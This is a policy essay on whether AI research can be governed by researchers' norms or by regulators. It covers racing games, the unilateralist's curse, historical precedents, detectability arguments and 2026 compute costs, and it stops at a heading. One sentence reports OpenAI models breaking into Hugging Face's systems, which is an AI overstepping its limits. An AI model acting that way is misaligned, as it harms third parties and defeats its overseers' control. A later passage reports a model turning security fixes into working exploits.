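# Can AI researchers govern their own field? Norms, monitoring and coordination in a science that needs few people and little equipment

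## What it means for researchers to govern their own field

Self-governance in science means that researchers, or the companies that employ them, set limits on their own work and uphold those limits with little involvement from government. Scientists sometimes agree, for example, not to run an experiment or publish a result. Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have all tried self-governance. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers doubt that any government could see the research well enough to control it. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) argues that people usually think outsiders should either regulate science stringently or leave it alone, and so overlook what researchers' own culture can do.

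### Rules on use and rules on research

A government can restrict what people do with AI, for instance by forbidding certain uses in hiring or policing. It can also restrict the work of making AI more capable. The EU AI Act's *Article 2*, which sets the law's scope, separates the two. The law covers systems that companies sell, supply or put to use in the European Union. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market or enters service. The law still covers tests in real-world conditions. According to a recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, the exemptions exist because the law should respect freedom of science.

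The subject here is restraint on research and development, which the AI Act mostly leaves alone, but research and use can overlap. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that the law can apply to them when they post code and models online alongside a paper. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its successor is both using AI and researching it. In July 2026, models belonging to the company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's own report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only inside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues from that incident that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover what they keep in-house. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating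 AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

California, New York and Illinois have now enacted oversight laws that apply directly to developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties make a developer write down and disclose what it does, but they don't settle whether it should run a given experiment.

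### The instruments

The least formal way for researchers to govern their field is through a norm, a shared expectation about what members do, enforced by reputation rather than law. The physicists who kept results on nuclear fission out of print in 1940 were following a norm. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research, such as the one American microbiologists observed on recombinant DNA (spliced genetic material) from mid-1974 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

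A gatekeeper is a person or organization whose consent a researcher needs, such as a journal, funder, employer or supplier. In the early 2000s, after some readers thought that two published studies could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for material open to misuse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this agreement as a restraint that may have worked despite having no legal status.

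Monitoring means checking whether members keep the rule, and a sanction is a penalty for breaking it. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied private rule-making and helped to organise it, describes good examples of both from commerce. Companies in the dolphin-safe tuna scheme pay an environmental group, Earth Island, to inspect canneries, docks and fishing vessels (Maurer 2017, *The New Self-Governance*). During the Great Depression the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members made 60 per cent of the quality women's wear sold in the United States, refused to supply retailers it considered unethical. At least 12,000 retailers complied. The guild ran random audits and tried violators until the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down under antitrust law (Maurer 2017, *Self-Governance in Science*).

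AI companies that police each other could run into antitrust law, because firms that agree to punish a rival can look a lot like a cartel. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists a direct sanction first among the requirements for an effective industry scheme, but adds that administering one may itself violate antitrust law.

### Two laboratories

Why would researchers who agree that some line of work is dangerous need monitoring and sanctions? Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow that work or race ahead with it. The payoffs below are invented and include everything a laboratory cares about, such as profit, prestige and safety. Laboratory A's payoff comes first in each cell.

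| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Trusting B to slow does not give A a reason to slow. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing is worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, so racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B. If a laboratory that races is caught with probability *m* and then loses *s* as a penalty, slowing becomes the better choice once *m* × *s* exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must be more than 2.

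If the danger is serious enough that a lone racer shares in the harm it creates, its payoff might fall from 4 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. A then does better by slowing if B slows (3 against 2) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Slowing is still worth 3*q*, but racing is now worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so slowing is better only when *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.4, racing is worth 1.4 and slowing 1.2, while at *q* = 0.6, racing is worth 1.6 and slowing 1.8.

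In this version, two laboratories that would both prefer to slow may race anyway because neither is confident enough that the other will slow. Monitoring can fix this without punishing anyone if it gives each side good enough evidence to raise *q* above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would be useless without a penalty.

Which game AI researchers are playing depends partly on how dangerous they believe the race to be. A laboratory director who thinks the danger is remote would put the payoff for racing while others hold back at 4, and one who thinks it is close would put it at 2. They can disagree about this in good faith, and the first would then see an agreement to hold back as a sacrifice, while the second would see it as self-enforcing.

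Both games are also played only once, whereas laboratories interact repeatedly. The economist Carl Shapiro modelled firms that earn a continuing premium for keeping a high standard, but can earn more by secretly lowering it until somebody notices. In Maurer's summary, enforcement works if customers watch so closely that cheating earns nothing, or if the premium is so large that its discounted future value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Outside auditors face a similar temptation, since they can collect the fee and quietly skimp on the work. A researcher's nearest equivalent to this premium is a good reputation, which matters less if breaching the standard would itself make the researcher rich or famous.

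### A thousand laboratories

Having more groups makes all of this worse, even when almost every group is reliable. Suppose each group independently has a 1% chance of breaking a norm over some period. The chance that at least one of *N* groups breaks it is then 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is about 10% for 10 groups, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. For 1,000 groups to have only a 10% chance of a breach, each would have to be roughly a hundred times less likely to break the norm. This matters most when a single breach undoes the restraint, as when somebody publishes a recipe that everyone else has kept quiet.

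That 1% need not be the share of rogues in a field, since Bostrom and colleagues show that someone may go ahead with a harmful initiative even when everyone means well. In their model, *N* agents each consider the same initiative, and each wants only the common good. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, *V*\*. Each agent estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the error, an agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as before.

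If an action's true value is −1 and agents' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half with four agents and about 97% with twenty. The group's average opinion may be sound, but its most optimistic member decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it and overpay.

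Both calculations assume that the groups act or err independently, but real research groups read the same papers and copy each other's caution. If their mistakes were perfectly correlated, a thousand groups would be no more likely to produce a breach than one, so the 99.99% figure is better read as an indication of the direction of the effect than as a forecast. Still, Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on shared judgment. There is little data on rare catastrophes, so people fall back on models, and their estimates vary widely.

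Armstrong argues more broadly that society often manages the curse already. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic molecule should pass it on, because later stages of drug testing are meant to catch side effects. The curse is a problem where no such stages exist, which Armstrong says happens with tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. In that 2016 reply, Armstrong put future AI in all three categories.

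Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. Agents might pool their information first, or hold a vote and abide by it while continuing to disagree ("comply in action, defy in thought"). They might also demand a bigger margin before acting. In one worked case, where true values are normally distributed around zero, a naive agent would act on any estimated value above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

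One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues that such unilateral action is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who turned out right better than the ones who did damage, and that past unilateralism may have done good only because people were otherwise too deferential. They concede that conformity would make matters worse in a field that already leans too far against acting alone, but they doubt that modern science is such a field, since it rewards originality and being first.

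### Rules that bind people who disagree

The curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's consent, any one member can block it, so the most pessimistic judgment decides. Maurer ran into this twice. Around 2000, a project to build a shared database of genetic mutations collapsed when three of some eighty members declared that holding a long-planned vote was unethical and would split the community. The majority went home without voting. A few years later, Maurer recalls, a single dissenter made almost two hundred synthetic biologists back down over an antiterrorism standard. In a field that insists on consensus, any member can veto a rule and could still break it if it were adopted.

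Maurer's third attempt, which involved companies that make artificial DNA to order, worked. Firms that had bitterly opposed a private standard reversed themselves once AstraZeneca, a large pharmaceutical company and a major customer, began praising self-regulation. In Maurer's account, such reversals happen because suppliers with high fixed costs and thin margins need steady orders to survive, so a large buyer (an "anchor firm") can dictate terms to them. The buyers need not be unanimous. Once enough of them insist on the standard, the rest don't have enough demand to keep even one low-standard supplier in business. In the tuna case, three canners accounted for 84 per cent of American sales, and after they agreed on a rule, dolphin deaths from fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007.

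In *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Maurer says that industry self-governance seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. Academic science has no such customers. Its nearest equivalent is the journal, and Maurer thinks the physicists of 1940 showed genius in recruiting editors, who were partly outside the community and could stand firm when some of its members objected.

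### Six cases and five questions

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke (2021) looked for precedents for AI among past efforts at self-governance. Loke did the work during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and gathered 20 leads from web searches, the literature (Maurer's above all) and colleagues. Loke spent an hour or two on each lead and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on each of three criteria: whether the leading actors were private, whether they addressed harm to third parties, and whether the effort concerned a technology. The first and third criteria counted double. Seven efforts scored as somewhat similar to AI development, but Loke dropped one of them, the making of an American aviation law, for lack of information.

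That left the fission physicists, Asilomar, attempts by biology journals to restrict publication, the synthetic biologists, the DNA manufacturers, and a nanotechnology effort. Loke judges the physicists and Asilomar the most successful. The American government often issued rules or guidance of its own after private rules were in place, as it did after the physicists, Asilomar and the DNA manufacturers.

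Loke then asked what made such efforts more likely to occur, and found five conditions, nearly all of them strongly present in the most successful cases. Loke cautions that the scores are "highly subjective", that six cases are few and several come from biotechnology, and that Loke is not a historian and is wary of inferring causes from a sequence of events. The sample also includes only efforts that people actually launched, so we can learn little from it about the occasions when the same conditions held and nobody tried.

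So the five conditions are weak as findings but more useful as questions to ask about every case. The games and the arithmetic suggest why each condition might matter.

1. Could people see the risk? The physicists' secrecy took hold as war made a German bomb plausible, while the nanotechnology effort had no comparable alarm and failed. Visible danger is what turns the lone racer's 4 into a 2.
2. Did the government look likely to step in? The organisers of Asilomar wanted in large part to avoid regulation by outsiders. The physicists faced no such threat, so the condition can't be essential.
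3. Was the field small? Four companies held 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA. Loke suspects that the AI community as a whole is too big, but that the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) may be few enough.
4. Did gatekeepers support the effort? Journals helped in the two most successful cases and large drug companies helped with DNA. The synthetic biologists had nobody in that role, and their effort failed. A gatekeeper cuts down the number of people whose restraint has to hold.
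5. Did eminent scientists support it? Enrico Fermi's reluctant agreement to withhold a result was a turning point in 1940. Paul Berg and David Baltimore stood behind the Asilomar recommendations, and those carried even though James Watson, as eminent as anyone there, voted against them.

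## The argument that AI research is too small and scattered to regulate

The doubt that governments could control AI research rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Governments could regulate earlier dangerous technologies because those technologies needed large, visible plants.
2. AI research needs no such plants.
3. So regulators cannot find the people doing it.
4. If one country regulates strictly anyway, the research moves to other countries.
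5. So governments cannot effectively restrict AI research.

Some people add a sixth step, that restraint must therefore come from researchers themselves. The first five steps come from several writers over the past 25 years, most of whom do not take the sixth.

### Knowledge without plants

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, made an early version of this argument in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, including machines more intelligent than people. Joy argued that building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. Individuals and small groups could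 misuse the new technologies without any of this, because "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." The products might also copy themselves, which could multiply the harm from a single accident.

Joy's answer was relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country that invents them may end up arming terrorists or hostile states.

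Joy thought relinquishment would need verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In 1945 people could separate military from commercial nuclear technology reasonably well, and they could measure the radioactivity from a test. The new technologies were harder to separate, and companies everywhere would be pursuing them. Joy therefore wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, and admitted that it would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. To support these inspections, scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost".

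The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought Joy wanted to give up far too much. Many groups with different goals were all making things smaller, he argued, so nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project. He wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a person, a company or a country. He also thought a ban on a broad field would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

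Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed that researchers should not build physical devices able to reproduce themselves in a natural environment. Researchers could also design devices that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. Rules like these leave most of the field unrestricted and place little burden on researchers. Kurzweil wanted them in addition to regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

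Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), another reply to Joy, also favours narrow voluntary limits but argues that less cautious or less benevolent developers will refuse even these. It concludes that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they have defences ready.

Kurzweil's claim about the underground depends on how well research can continue there. A field that needs only knowledge can continue in hiding at close to full speed. But hiding will greatly slow a field that needs expensive machines, many specialists and paying customers, and a ban that leaves only slow, hidden research has achieved much of what its supporters wanted. So even in 2000 the disagreement was partly about what the research would require.

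### The garage and the oath

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He pointed to the failure to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear programmes and argued that AI would be even harder to stop. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to strong AI (a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving), and people will probably discover more. A bomb also takes infrastructure and money that most groups other than states don't have. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage", McGinnis wrote, and the institutions then doing it were no richer than colleges. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology".

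McGinnis also thought that governments would not want to stop developing AI, because better computing wins wars. He argued that if the United States alone gave it up, rogue nations would have more reason to pursue it.

McGinnis calls the scientists' oath Joy's main idea for putting relinquishment into practice, which understates the importance of the inspections Joy also wanted. McGinnis's objections to the oath are still good. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they don't share Joy's forecasts. Governments that need advances in computing for defence would not let their scientists keep it. Private industry would pay well for the forbidden work. Even scientists who wanted to comply would find it difficult, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

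Disagreement over forecasts, military pressure and money all make racing more attractive, as in the two-laboratory games. But discoveries would be hard to predict even if everybody were willing to hold back. Researchers can see what a rule against self-copying devices forbids, whereas a rule against anything that might one day lead to dangerous AI could cover a good deal of mathematics, statistics and chip design. Kurzweil's narrow rules look more workable, though somebody still has to find an equally clear line within AI.

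McGinnis proposed that the government support safe AI instead of restricting the dangerous kind. As the National Institutes of Health do in American medicine, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would award grants to projects that both advance AI and build in safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it succeeded. McGinnis doubted that a prize would work, because the government could not define "friendly" AI clearly enough to say who had won. If friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help protect people from dangerous AI.

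This approach avoids the problem of finding researchers, because they apply for the money, but it doesn't restrain those who don't apply. McGinnis could accept that partly because he thought the danger was exaggerated. He thought AI would not inherit the drive for power that evolution gave to animals, and that programmers could cure mere indifference to people by making AI weigh human values. Someone less confident about that would want to know what happens if a small group working in a garage ignores the safe designs.

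### Hidden people and hidden dangers

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, explained in more detail why AI might escape regulators. He argued that nuclear technology, mass-produced goods and industrial pollution all required costly facilities, so only governments and large corporations could create most such hazards. The people who ran the facilities generally had to be on site. Regulators therefore had little trouble identifying who was creating a risk and where.

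Scherer gave AI research four features that upset this, two of which unhelpfully sound the same.

- Research is discreet when it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer thought McGinnis had overstated the resources required, since anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station.
- It is diffuse when the people working on one component are far apart. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On a single day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. Their profiles placed them in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and some gave no location at all.
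- It is discrete when people make the components separately, without coordinating. Somebody who improves a shared library usually can't know who will later build it into what. Commercial components bought off the shelf raise the same difficulty.
- It is opaque when outsiders can't see how the finished system works. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics as well as manufacturers understand how they fit together. An AI system may contain proprietary code whose defects neither customers nor the companies that build on it can detect.

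The fourth step of the argument is Scherer's point that low infrastructure costs would let even large firms move AI work offshore if they found domestic rules too intrusive, and that many probably would, given the competitive advantages at stake.

Discreetness and diffuseness make it hard to find the researchers. Discreteness and opacity make it hard to recognise the danger even after finding them, possibly even for the researchers themselves. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published a commentary on Scherer's article that identifies diffuseness and opacity as the most serious problems. Regulating diffuse teams requires coordination between countries, which has a poor record on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

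But Scherer did not conclude that regulation was hopeless, because people who can develop AI discreetly and diffusely will not necessarily do so. Google bought more than a dozen AI and robotics firms in 2013 and 2014, including the British company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, and nearly every other large technology company had its own AI project. One person with a personal computer could still do AI work, but economies of scale, money and skilled staff gave large companies a considerable advantage. The most significant advances might therefore come from large, visible corporations of the kind regulators already knew how to deal with.

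Scherer thought this especially likely if computing power proved crucial. One estimate put the human brain's capacity at around 10^18 operations per second, while a typical laptop of 2012 managed about 5 × 10^10, so matching one brain would take 20 million laptops, or about thirty of the most powerful supercomputers of the time. Comparisons between brains and computers are very rough, and nobody knew in 2016 whether AI would need that much computing power. Scherer suggested that if it did, only national governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years.

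IEET agrees that big companies are easier to regulate, but notes that they also have considerable power to lobby. So regulators can find developers more easily when research is concentrated in big companies, but may still have trouble controlling them.

Scherer's own proposal used the courts. An agency would certify AI systems as safe. The makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay even if nobody could show they had been careless. This gives companies a reason to submit their systems for certification, and a court can act after an accident even if it didn't know about the project beforehand. The proposal would do little against a developer with no money to lose. Scherer also accepts that regulation after the fact may fail where the risk is catastrophic, because a catastrophe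 might leave nobody to sue.

Scherer also explains why grants of the kind McGinnis wanted would not be enough on their own. Private spending on AI would far exceed them, and developers would still need an incentive or legal duty to use the safety features that came out of the funded research.

### What an inspector could look for

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, revived the argument in June 2026. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI at home. He doubts that they can regulate the development of more capable systems, and begins his case with a scale of detectability.

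| Work | What it needs | What outsiders can look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors, uranium or plutonium | Plants visible to satellites, tremors from tests, traces in the air, movements of material |
| Biological weapons | A sophisticated laboratory, expertise, pathogens or synthetic DNA | Orders for dangerous DNA sequences, large trials on animals or people, a vaccination campaign to protect the attacker's own side |
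| AI | Commercially available chips, published methods | Nothing distinctive, according to Koonin |

Even nuclear inspection is imperfect, and Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for periods. For AI, Koonin sees no chokepoint at all, meaning no scarce input or facility that dangerous work depends on. Anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) in seconds and send them across the world. From outside, a rented cluster of computers looks the same whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. AI may also weaken the checks on biology by helping people design dangerous DNA sequences that database screening doesn't detect.

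Koonin overstates the case here. Koonin writes that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice," but both leave records. The company that rents out the computers has the customer's name and billing history, and may be able to tell much more about the work than a satellite can. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion weights. Even if a project of that size went unnoticed, it wouldn't follow that someone could train a frontier model unnoticed. Koonin also describes frontier development in one place as concentrated in a few private companies and in another as the pursuit of hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries, and these descriptions call for very different policies.

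Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements only while doing so suits them, which Koonin calls the self-interest problem. This objection would hold even if AI research could not be done in a garage and violations were easy to detect. Governments have promised for decades to cut greenhouse gas emissions and have fallen far short, because particular groups bear the costs now while everybody shares the benefits later. A country that restricted AI would lose military power as well as money. Koonin expects democracies to comply in ways that others can observe and authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional, so a treaty would hold back the wrong side. Signatories have repeatedly violated the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which Joy had held up as models.

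The other difficulty is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has valuable civilian uses. A country that holds it back gives up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Oncologists, farmers and teachers will object, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. Koonin also does not expect present opposition to AI in the United States to support lasting limits on development, because much of it concerns AI's energy use and its role in hiring, policing and the media.

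Koonin also considers a proposal to supervise AI companies the way examiners supervise banks. Banks accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models for anyone to use.

Even so, Koonin does not recommend leaving the matter to researchers. Koonin wants governments to:

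- admit that no framework will control AI development worldwide;
- make frontier companies in the United States keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, open to a government body in confidence;
- strengthen infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and protect model weights from theft;
- keep the United States at the frontier, on the view that it matters who gets there;
- seek international agreements on a few narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems;
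- fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave.

The record-keeping duty only makes sense if officials know which companies to ask. Koonin would accept this, since the claim is that a government can see what its own frontier companies are doing but cannot constrain development everywhere else. That is much weaker and easier to believe than the claim that AI research is invisible.

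### Could colleagues do what inspectors cannot?

Even if the first five steps are right and governments cannot effectively restrict AI research, it doesn't follow that researchers can. If an inspector can't find a project because it occupies a spare room and leaves no trace, other researchers may not be able to find it either. And if nobody can tell from a system's code that it is dangerous, a colleague who reads the code can't tell either.

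In the prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty had to exceed 1 for slowing down to be the better choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that government inspectors catch a violator 5% of the time and can impose a penalty of 10, while colleagues catch one 30% of the time but can impose a penalty of only 2, through lost reputation. The expected penalty is then 0.5 under the law and 0.6 under the norm, and neither is enough. If colleagues report what they see to the government, however, the 30% chance of detection combines with the penalty of 10 to give 3, well above the threshold. Joy's whistleblowers would have worked roughly this way.

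All of this depends on colleagues seeing more than inspectors do, and often they should. Researchers hear who has changed jobs and which problems a rival group has suddenly stopped discussing, and they can grasp what a result implies sooner than an official can. Scientists who want credit also have to show somebody their work. But a company that keeps its methods secret has little need of such credit, and a hobbyist or a military laboratory may not care what the profession thinks. If colleagues' chance of detecting a violation falls to 5% as well, reporting adds nothing.

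Unlike inspection, a norm can work without any detection, because someone who believes that an experiment is wrong won't run it even in secret. But everyone able to run the experiment has to share that belief, and McGinnis's first objection to the oath was that many scientists would not. A field that is cheap to enter also has many groups, and each one adds to the chance of a breach. So the second premise, if true, damages self-governance at least as badly as it damages regulation.

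If dangerous AI research is in fact concentrated in a few large companies, they might well be able to watch each other and agree on limits, but officials can find them too. Most conditions that make self-governance easier also make regulation easier, so it is odd to recommend self-governance on the ground that regulation is impossible.

The better case for researchers governing themselves rests on the fourth step, about work moving abroad. A professional norm can cross borders that a national law can't, because a researcher who moves from London to Singapore keeps many of the same colleagues and wants to publish in the same journals. Companies in different countries could in principle agree on a limit before their governments do. But they might not keep to it, since the self-interest and useful applications that Koonin describes tempt researchers and companies as much as they tempt states.

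### Which premises depend on the facts

The first premise, a claim about history, fits nuclear weapons better than biology. Even where it holds, the third step doesn't quite follow, because regulators who can't look for a large plant can still require suppliers to keep records, read what researchers publish and protect whistleblowers. Koonin's own account of biology includes such a case, where regulators may not see a small laboratory but can see the company that sells it DNA.

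The fourth step is also factual and partly depends on the second. The firms Scherer describes could leave easily because they had little to move. A company that relies on large data centres has to find chips, electricity and staff in the new country, and a government willing to leave it alone. A garage project could move even more easily, but it would have no reason to if nobody can find it, as this argument assumes.

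The fifth step also depends on how much a few evaders matter. A rule that covers 95% of the field may be worth little if a single group could do irreparable harm with modest equipment, but it could be worth a great deal if the danger comes only from the most capable systems and evaders lag years behind. Koonin would add that the rule could do harm if the remaining 5% belonged to a hostile state that used the time to catch up.

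The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, and the evidence for that premise is dated. McGinnis was describing the college-sized budgets of 2010, and Scherer wrote before it was clear how much compute would matter. "AI research" also covers work with very different needs, so the premise could be false of training a frontier model and still true of inventing a method that lets everyone train models more cheaply.

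## What AI research needs in 2026: chips, money and people

"AI research" can mean trying an idea on a small model, training a frontier model, or copying and adapting a model someone else trained. Writers who picture it happening in a garage are mostly thinking of small or copied models, while their critics are thinking of frontier models.

All of this work uses compute, the computing power that trains, tests or runs AI systems, but in wildly different amounts. Researchers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual sums that a chip performs). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into money with a simple formula:

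cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu take a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, assume 15–35% utilisation in most training, and put the rental price at $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, $2 buys about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP.

The table applies those two values to three models. The first two rows also use the common rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter (or weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The figure for Grok 4, the largest training run publicly known, comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.

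| Model | Training compute | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 17 billion tokens | 10^20 FLOP | 94 | $190 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 million | $12 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 470 million | $940 million |

The bottom row costs about five million times as much as the top one.

### Trying an idea

A student can afford $190, and nobody would notice the purchase. Important ideas have come from experiments not much bigger than this. In 2017 eight people described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and trained the larger of their models on eight chips in three and a half days.

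But researchers often can't tell from a small test whether an idea will still help in a model a million times larger. Companies find out by running experiments at several scales, which cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10% of that went on the final training of models it released, and the rest went on scaling experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

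Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company wants to be sure its method is right before it commits to a large training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which quotes Douglas, cites Grok 4 as a possible cautionary example. Its developer trained it on more data than any other model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect it lacked improvements the other companies had found by experiment.

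A follower might skip much of this work by learning what succeeded elsewhere. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, because its share is close to OpenAI's. These estimates are weak evidence either way, since they cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Both followers still spent well over $100 million in a year.

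### Training a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Poleg uses Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The $940 million in the table is higher than many such estimates partly because it assumes that the developer rents every chip at a market price. Poleg instead counts a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run takes up.

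The run itself is a small part of what a frontier company needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, counted in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, about 615,000. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

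The workforce is also large, though less strikingly so. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July 2026, and presumably many of their colleagues did not. Scherer's guess that only governments and large corporations could build the strongest AI looks right for training at the frontier.

### Copying and adapting a model

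Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has already paid for the training and published the trained parameters. Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model that came out on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which takes about 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, running the model costs about $28 an hour.

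Adapting the model can also be cheap. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the same rule of thumb, training it further on 100 million tokens would take roughly 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or $60 of chip time. The actual cost would be higher because a model this large is awkward to train on a few chips, but even fifty times as much is only $3,000.

Smaller models need even fewer resources, and for them the picture of AI research done in a garage is accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. It also describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

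### Why compute can be a chokepoint

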